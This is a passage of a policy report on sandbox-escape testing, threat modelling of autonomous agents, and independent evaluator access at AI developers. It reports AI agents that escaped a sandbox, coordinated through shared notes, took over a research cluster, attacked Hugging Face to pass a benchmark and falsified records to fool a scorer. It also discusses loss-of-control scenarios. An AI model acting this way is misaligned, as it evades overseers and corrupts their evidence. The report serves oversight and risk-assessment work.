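An adapting agent breaks the assumptions behind the formula. OpenAI's supposedly separate agents left each other notes, so once one had found a route, the others no longer had the same small chance of escaping. Even agents that never communicate are attacking the same sandbox, and may share the same blind spots. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If the outcomes of trials have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials carry about as much information as

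$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 trials and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 19 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 16%. Nobody knows the right correlation for sandbox escapes, and Singh and colleagues list confidence intervals that allow for dependence among the research still to be done.

The chance of escape isn't constant either. OpenAI's agents misbehaved more on harder tasks and longer runs, so 300 one-hour trials are weak evidence about a four-day job. Better trials would last as long as the real work, include some impossible tasks, and let agents share what they learn. An inspector should then count a week-long attack by 300 cooperating agents as a single trial. Few companies could afford enough of these trials to get a useful statistical bound, which is a good reason to rely more on the design of the boundary and less on the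 number of trials.

### Practical limits

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a sandbox, and no inspector will know. A duty on the model's developer doesn't bind that person. Law-abiding businesses would comply with a duty on whoever operates an agent. Legislators could also require cloud providers to offer a sandbox for agents. Criminals would ignore these rules, so other people's servers would still need their own defences.

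Some agents can't do their jobs inside a closed environment. For example, a new invoicing program may have to connect to the live customer database. A rule that prohibited this would only push the company to call its agent something else to avoid the rule. A workable clause would treat the live database as an approved system if there is a tested backup, the agent's access key cannot delete records, and a person approves the final switch.

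Testing costs are hardest on small firms. If one realistic trial of the invoicing job costs $50, then 3,000 trials cost $150,000, and each new model version requires a new set of trials. The EU's Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their safety reports, which reduces paperwork without weakening the sandbox. A cloud provider could spread the cost of testing a standard sandbox over thousands of customers. But its tests would cover only the parts that customers cannot change, so each firm would still have to check its own keys and any mirror it has added.

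## How a threat model for an autonomous system is built

A company that can run only a few realistic trials of its sandbox needs a threat model to decide which attacks are most worth trying. In computer security, Rescorla explains, a threat model describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, along with their abilities and aims. A threat model for high-autonomy AI also has to cover accidents, because an agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. It should end in a decision about whether the agent may run.

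### From assets to a decision

The assessor starts by listing what needs protecting. For the invoicing job, that includes the customer records, the accuracy of the bills and the cloud budget. The list should also include things the company doesn't own, such as other firms' servers, because otherwise the threat model will miss attacks by the agent on outsiders.

The next step is to list the people and things that could cause harm. Rescorla lists the model's provider, the suppliers of its training data (who could tamper with the data), its customers, the outside documents they give it and the outside systems it contacts. If any of these misbehaves, it can make the whole system misbehave. The agent itself also belongs on the list.

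The assessor then traces the routes from each source of harm to each asset and lists the safeguard that should stop each step. A step with no safeguard counts as a finding even before the assessor has made any estimates.

Likelihood and severity need separate estimates, because a rare disaster and a weekly nuisance call for different responses even if they cost the same on average. The assessor then works out the residual risk, which *Belief at Risk* (2026) treats as a simple fraction of the original risk $R$:

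$$R_{\text{residual}}=(1-\kappa)R$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, so safeguards that remove 80% leave 20%. Measuring $\kappa$ for an agent is not trivial.

Finally, someone with authority accepts the residual risk, adds a safeguard, removes some of the agent's permissions or cancels the job. The threat model should name that person and list the changes that would reopen the decision. Without this step, the engineer has a list of dangers but no decision on whether the job can start.

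### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and works backwards to the ways of achieving it. Engineers have long used the same idea, under the name of fault trees, to study breakdowns in nuclear reactors. If an attacker needs every step on a route to succeed, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several routes will do, the assessor calculates the chance that they don't all fail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write these rules as

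$$P_{\text{route}}=\prod_i p_i,\qquad P_{\text{any}}=1-\prod_k(1-P_k)$$

where the second formula assumes that the routes are independent.

Suppose an outsider wants the customer records. In this invented example, the outsider has a 10% chance of taking over the agent with hidden instructions and a 5% chance of stealing its cloud key. Either method gets the records only if the key can read the live database, which has a 50% chance. The chance that the outsider takes over the agent, steals the key or does both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Because both methods depend on the same database access, that total is halved once, to about 7%.

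The tree is useful mainly because it shows where to direct effort. A perfect defence against hidden instructions would still leave a 2.5% chance of theft through the stolen key. Removing the key's permission to read the database would close both routes.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that trees are poor at representing feedback and causes that affect several branches at once. An attack tree is also built around an attacker's goal, so the assessor can easily overlook accidents.

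### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed for safety engineering, covers accidents better. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that it treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. Its five steps might look like this for the invoicing job:

1. Define the losses and hazards. Customers could receive wrong bills if the old database disappears before the new one is complete.
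2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get. The engineer instructs the agent, the agent commands the databases, and the engineer's only feedback is the evening summary.
3. List the unsafe control actions. The agent might delete the old database too early, stop copying before the end or fail to report a problem.
4. Work out why each could happen. The agent wrote its own tests and left out refunds, so it reports success and the engineer approves the deletion.
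5. Turn the causes into requirements. A program that the agent can't edit must compare the two databases, and the company must keep the old one for 30 days.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA's targets as hazards among components that are each working "as designed". Such hazards can arise without an attacker or a broken component.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a user who books an appointment at a sexual health clinic that clashes with a work meeting. The calendar agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. They propose using STPA to derive rules that software outside the agent enforces on every tool call. The rules would forbid some actions, require some, allow some freely and require the user's confirmation for others. In a mathematical model of the system, an automated checker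 quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, though it examined only sequences of limited length.

The researchers deliberately chose an agent with three tools because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose one. The assessor of the software-engineering agent could therefore probably get guarantees for a few dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, but not for all of the agent's work.

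STPA considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so an assessor can finish with 200 unsafe actions and no ranking. It is also less suited to analysing an opponent who studies the safeguards and looks for the easiest way past them. An attack tree helps with that, so an assessor of a high-autonomy system needs both methods.

Companies will be tempted to have an AI model write the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools, and one hazard it lists is that someone could tamper with the system description to influence the result. The tool therefore needs its own entry in the threat model.

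### What high autonomy changes

An agent may look for a way around a restriction, so the assessor has to count the agent itself as a possible source of harm even if no outsider has interfered with it.

The evidence on whether people could lose control of AI agents is weaker than the public debate suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to such a loss of control. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against it. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting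 the same behaviour in real use.

The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically without taking unacceptable risks. An assessor should therefore list every harmful action the agent's tools allow, rather than wait for evidence from such tests.

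Copies of an agent make the list of routes harder to compile because they can share what they discover, as OpenAI's agents did. An assessor should therefore treat every service that more than one agent can write to as a possible route, and consider what a whole group could do with it.

A new model version can make the threat model obsolete even if its test scores are similar to the old version's. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several risky conditions to get one loss-of-control score. This score correlated with failures in simulated long tasks (0.57), which makes it useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. In the same paper, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to loss of control. A company that replaces one model with an equally capable one should therefore repeat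 the assessment.

In a threat model, a system's permissions matter as much as its capabilities. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that the science of measuring capabilities is too immature to support governance alone. It recommends starting with where the system will work, what its tools make possible and what it is permitted to do with them. The invoicing company can apply this advice because it can make a key read-only in a few minutes, whereas it can do very little about the model's inclinations. Apollo Research also warns that a future system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access, so it would be sensible for someone other than the supervising engineer to approve any new permission during the job.

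### A small threat model for the invoicing job

The table covers the last stage of the job, when the agent has to connect to the live customer database.

| | Hidden instructions | Overstepping the task | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An outsider who plants text in a package's documentation | The agent, with no attacker | An outsider or a dishonest employee |
| Route | The agent follows the text and sends customer records to a stranger's server | The agent takes "have everything working by Thursday" as permission to delete the old database | The thief finds a cloud key in a log and uses it from another computer |
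| Safeguards | Screened packages, network rules, alerts on large transfers | Tested backup, a key that can't delete, human approval of the final switch | Keys kept outside the sandbox, narrow permissions, expiry on Friday |
| Likelihood | Moderate | Low with the safeguards, high without them | Low |
| Severity | High, because nobody can recall leaked records | Moderate, because the backup works | High until someone cancels the key |
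| Residual risk | Hostile text in an approved package | Wrong bills that pass every test | Misuse before Friday |
| Decision | Go ahead if the key can read only the tables the job needs | Go ahead and keep the old database for 30 days | Remove keys from all logs first |

Words like "moderate" are hard to compare with the price of a safeguard, so the company might put numbers on the hidden instructions. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the company's agents come across such instructions 50 times a year, the boundary fails in 1% of cases, staff fail to notice 20% of those failures in time, and each unnoticed failure costs $500,000:

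$$50\times 0.01\times 0.20\times \$500{,}000=\$50{,}000\ \text{a year}$$

The company could also pay $20,000 a year for better monitoring, which would cut the share of unnoticed failures from 20% to 5%. Whether that is worth buying depends on how often the boundary fails:

| Chance that the boundary fails | Expected loss a year | Saving from better monitoring | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $3,750 | No |
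| 1% | $50,000 | $37,500 | Yes |
| 10% | $500,000 | $375,000 | Yes |

The answer is proportional to this input, so a tenfold change can reverse the decision. Even 300 clean, independent trials would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which is not enough for the company to decide whether to buy the monitoring.

The other inputs are easy to get wrong too. The 20% miss rate has to apply to attacks that have already got past the boundary. Attackers skilled enough to do that may also be good at avoiding alarms. If staff miss 60% of these attacks, the expected loss triples to $150,000. The average doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. With the original figures, the company would lose nothing in about nine years out of ten and at least $500,000 in the other, which a small firm might not survive.

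Test results can also mislead if the assessor confuses a run with an attempt. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a failure rate measured under one step limit is not the chance of failure per attempt. If agents escape in 18% of runs, they could be making one attempt per run at a boundary that stops 82% of attempts, or 20 attempts per run at a boundary that stops 99%. The company needs a better boundary in the first case, but in the second it might do more good by ending the run after the third attempt.

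### From evaluation results to risk estimates

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, where a worrying test result triggers a particular safeguard. This does not show how much risk the safeguard removes. To try to fill this gap, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing and ransomware, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.

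The researchers first estimated figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on incident data and expert review. They then asked how each figure would change if the attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The answers were ranges, and a computer repeatedly drew values from them and combined those values to estimate a range for the annual damage.

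Collecting estimates from human experts was laborious. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and a full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert. They gave ranges and reasons, discussed them in a workshop and then revised their figures.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert should presumably give a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to be adjusting.

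For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. They could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were larger, sometimes more than ten times as large.

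The best models of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. These decreases look more like a flaw in the method than a real drop in risk. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

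All nine scenarios involve people using AI to attack someone, so they are closer to the stolen-credentials column of the invoicing table than to the case of an agent that oversteps its task. The team believed the method would extend to loss of control but had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. An assessor would also have less to build on for loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the shared public catalogue of attackers' steps used in cybersecurity.

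### Whether the numbers mislead

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Many of the experts' concerns would apply to the $50,000 estimate. Where data are sparse, adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, though a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Checking every pair of inputs for such links soon becomes impractical, since five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make 45.

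A risk model also includes only the scenarios that someone thought of, so its total is more like a lower bound. This is a problem for a regulator who wants assurance that the risk is below a limit. Nobody can check the total against experience either, because the catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, but agents have no operating record comparable to aviation's.

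Supporters of quantification reply that a rating of "moderate" rests on the same guesses but doesn't show them. If one assessor puts the chance of a boundary failure at 0.1% and another at 10%, both might write "unlikely" and never discover that they disagree. With numbers, they can see which experiment would resolve the disagreement. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is far easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" rise. Jackson and colleagues also note that two models can produce different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of safeguards, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

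The reply is convincing for choosing between safeguards, but much less so for showing that a company's risk is below a legal limit, because that requires an upper bound and these methods mostly produce lower bounds. A regulator would probably learn more from the ranges, their sources and a list of the routes left out than from a single total. The company could still choose inputs that make its risk look low, so someone outside the company would have to check them.

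### Scenarios in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code follows much the same steps as those above. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks in a structured way. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios, models the routes to harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance, adding a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The Code calls the modelling step "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

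The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. They must write "appropriate" scenarios, with no minimum number or level of detail, and the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". They must use at least state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. METR (2025) has published an example framework that companies can adapt, written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code. METR cautions that the example may not fully comply with the Code and isn't necessarily METR's ideal.

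The Code's list of sources of risk suits high-autonomy AI fairly well, because it includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and collusion between AI systems. The Code's limits suit it less well. For the four named risks, developers must define the limits in terms of the model's capabilities, while other measures are optional. A developer could therefore set limits that stay the same when a customer gives the agent keys that let it do more. The Code also applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so the invoicing company would not need to write any scenarios under it.

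A developer writing loss-of-control scenarios can draw on existing research. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, which it used to define three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The Hugging Face incident would probably count as a deviation.

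*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that do AI research inside a developer. In its scenarios, agents falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the data for the next model, or use the developer's computers for unauthorised research. Agents might also copy themselves onto the internet, or outsiders might steal the software and use it to build more powerful systems. Clymer and colleagues describe some of the later steps, such as rapid self-improvement, as speculative.

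OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster, which is close to the unauthorised-use scenario, but they apparently did it to pass a test. Clymer and colleagues were mostly concerned with agents that conceal misaligned goals, so an assessor who looked only for hidden goals could have missed these agents. The Code requires developers to take account of serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so frontier developers that have signed it should now have a scenario for this kind of takeover.

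## Who can do the threat modelling independently, and with what access

A developer that writes its own loss-of-control scenarios also decides which ones to leave out. The EU's Code of Practice, the FRONTIER Act and developers' recent pledges all provide for outside assessors to correct for this. But an assessor can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer for an invitation, data and permission to publish.

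### The parts of independence

If the invoicing company hires a consultant to check its threat model, the consultant's independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who sets the scope, what they can see, who controls publication and what happens after a bad finding. The company could weaken any of these protections. It might pick a consultant known for short, favourable reports, who will want more work next year. It might ask about the virtual machine but not the package mirror, withhold the logs or insist on approving the report. It could also start the job despite an alarming report.

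Failures of scope and access probably do the most damage, because they limit what the assessor can find. A consultant who can't publish can still warn the company about the mirror, but only if they know it exists. Who chooses and pays the assessor matters less directly, by affecting what the assessor is willing to write down.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet these conditions even if the developer set the scope of the evaluation.

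### Following a plan and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan, and an assessor can judge whether the plan is any good. If the invoicing company's plan lets agents fetch packages only through the mirror, an auditor can confirm from the logs that they did so. But the mirror might still have an open route to the internet. Finding such a route requires questioning the plan, which is what most threat modelling involves.

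METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether Anthropic adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A compliance audit could have missed this problem, because a company can follow its procedure and still support its conclusion poorly. METR (2026) published its original review together with the updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion.

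The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Its annual audit would test compliance, and its licensed verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would judge adequacy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says safeguards are adequate if, with them in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That would be a hard judgement for a security specialist, who would have to weigh a small chance of disaster against benefits that might include new medicines and cheaper invoicing. A developer with optimistic forecasts of those benefits could also justify more risk.

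### Levels of access

Outside testing used to concentrate on the model alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early versions of the company's models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise during internal use, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, models may notice they are being tested.

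Developers have since gone further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The levels of access now look roughly like this:

| What the assessor can use | Example | What it could show about the software-engineering agent |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Any customer | Whether the agent obeys hostile text in a document |
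| Versions not yet released | OpenAI's outside testers since GPT-4 | The same, but early enough to delay a release |
| Internal models and their reasoning | METR's pilot with four developers | Whether the agent realised it was overstepping |
| Records and interviews that the developer supplies | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | What agents did in real runs, as far as the records go |
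| Employee-like access | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Whether staff ignored an alert about the mirror |

Only the last two levels would be much use for a threat model of the whole system. An assessor who can only talk to the model won't learn, for example, that hundreds of jobs share a mirror.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an unusually full account of the terms on which they investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July 2026. Two METR staff and one from Redwood planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI published its own.

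OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the agreement limited it to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as a model for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether agents would do worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Those questions probably matter most to anyone writing a threat model of OpenAI's next agent.

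The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They could trace three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. A report based only on these transcripts would have described a minority of the attack, selected by the company under investigation.

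For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, found with a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set, although a few of the matches were only probable. Even allowing for sampling error, the agents in the set wrote at least about 95% of the messages. A legal right of access should include enough data to run a check like this, because otherwise the assessor can't tell whether the developer has supplied the complete record or only the parts that suit it.

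The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. They could request more data and question staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

Three people had six days to analyse 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, which made it an awkward choice for the analysis.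 Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught one.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions as part of an effort to fool the benchmark's scorer. The investigators found only cases that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification, because it would be harder to find.

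METR followed its usual policy of taking no fee, though it accepted the computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators adjusted structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

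### The case against METR, and the defence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, the developer can withdraw any authority it has, and it is too close to the people it assesses. Most of this argument applies equally to OpenAI. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

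Wijk and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their honesty. They stand by their conclusions despite worrying about future invitations. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming and expanded the data it provided when they asked, and that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. The report also includes much that a friendly assessor might have left out, such as agents recognising that the attack was unethical and joining it anyway.

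The point about authority is harder to answer, because the investigators, however honest, could not pursue a question that OpenAI had put out of scope. A developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone, leaving the public without a report.

### Embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team consists of six people using the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can, however,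 require some redactions.

That power mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

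Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. It has the staff that METR lacks, but it looks less independent.

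OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal use and whether it would be detectable in a model's reasoning. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*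 sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

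A narrow scope is reasonable for a study of one kind of behaviour but suits threat modelling less well, because a route that everyone has overlooked is likely to fall outside it. At OpenAI in June, an agreed scope might well have left out the package mirror.

### Assessors under the EU Code and the American bills

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to an existing one or the developer searches early but finds nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and passes any available reports to the AI Office.

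The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is much more detailed. To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any material limit on its access in its reports. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

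After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The penalties for failing to respond are clearer than those for failing to fix the problem. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

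A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to be licensed. New organisations could start work sooner, including those whose unusual methods an official might reject. But the government would lose its easiest way to punish a careless or overly compliant assessor, which is to revoke its licence.

The grades below are rough judgements of how well each arrangement protects the assessor from the developer's influence. The FRONTIER Act column is based on the provisions in the July text, which nobody has tested.

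| Part of independence | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | EU Code | FRONTIER Act's IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Weak: OpenAI invited them | Weak: Anthropic did | Weak: OpenAI did | Weak: the developer | Partial: the developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Partial: no fee, but free credits | Partial: METR normally takes no fee, but works on company equipment | Partial: METR, at least, normally takes no fee | Weak: no separate fund | Weak: presumably the developer, with funding disclosed |
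| Who sets the scope | Weak: dates set by OpenAI, many topics excluded | Partial: a broad role that Anthropic defined | Partial: agreed projects | Partial: the Code names four risks | Strong: the statute, plus extra assessments on official request |
| What they can see | Partial: supplied records and interviews | Strong: employee-like access | Partial: on site, within the scope | Partial: mainly the model | Strong: a legal right to unredacted records |
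| Who controls publication | Partial: redactions, disclosed | Partial: no veto, but heavy redactions | Partial: redactions and delays | Partial: reports go to the AI Office | Strong: officials see everything and can review redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | Weak: publicity | Weak: publicity | Weak: publicity and a dispute process | Partial: the developer must reconsider the risk | Partial: deadlines, referrals and possible emergency orders |

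Anthropic's arrangement is the only voluntary one graded strong on access, because it gives assessors employee-like access. A voluntary scheme can therefore do well on access. But the developer still chooses the assessor in every arrangement. That would be the obvious thing for legislators to change, perhaps by having the regulator assign assessors.

### Secrets and goodwill

Developers have a reason to control what assessors publish. Publication could help attackers, and a full account of how a model was trained would help competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication, citing trade secrets. Giving assessors an employee's permissions also creates a security risk, because someone could steal their accounts.

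Most of this is a reason to limit who reads a report, not what the assessor sees. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose narrow security rules on IVOs, and would allow auditors to be restricted to reading documents on the premises without taking notes. The public would get a redacted version that described and justified the redactions. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original. Under this process, someone with no stake in Anthropic could decide whether the evidence missing from METR's November report had to stay secret.

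Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and voluntary offers can shrink quickly, as OpenAI's did between its September pledge and its November programme. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether even Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Supporters of voluntary access can reply that it has produced results while Congress has passed nothing, and that staff tell invited evaluators things they might keep from an inspector. The second point would worry me less if evaluators had a statutory right of access to fall back on, since they could still work cooperatively with staff.

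### Few assessors and few clients

The same evaluators keep appearing. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and previously ran the four-company pilot. Six people at a company where AI agents write most of the code can follow only a fraction of what happens at most. Expertise matters as well as staff numbers. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about whether the science is ready.

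Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make the shortage worse. Many people who understand frontier models have worked at a developer or have friends at one, so Gyges's accounting standard might disqualify much of the field. A cooling-off period and public disclosure of ties would exclude fewer people. The invoicing company can find a reviewer more easily, because an ordinary security consultant can check its keys and mirror without expertise in how models learn.

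A shortage of qualified evaluators can also suspend the legal duty. Under the EU Code, a developer that can't find one may go ahead without an evaluation by one. The FRONTIER Act's requirement would start no earlier than a year after the first IVO that can take a client is licensed, so slow licensing could delay it indefinitely. The bill does let IVOs subcontract specialist work, and it requires an annual report to Congress on the market. Funding from companies such as Accenture should help train more assessors, but this will take years, and those assessors will owe their careers to the industry they assess.

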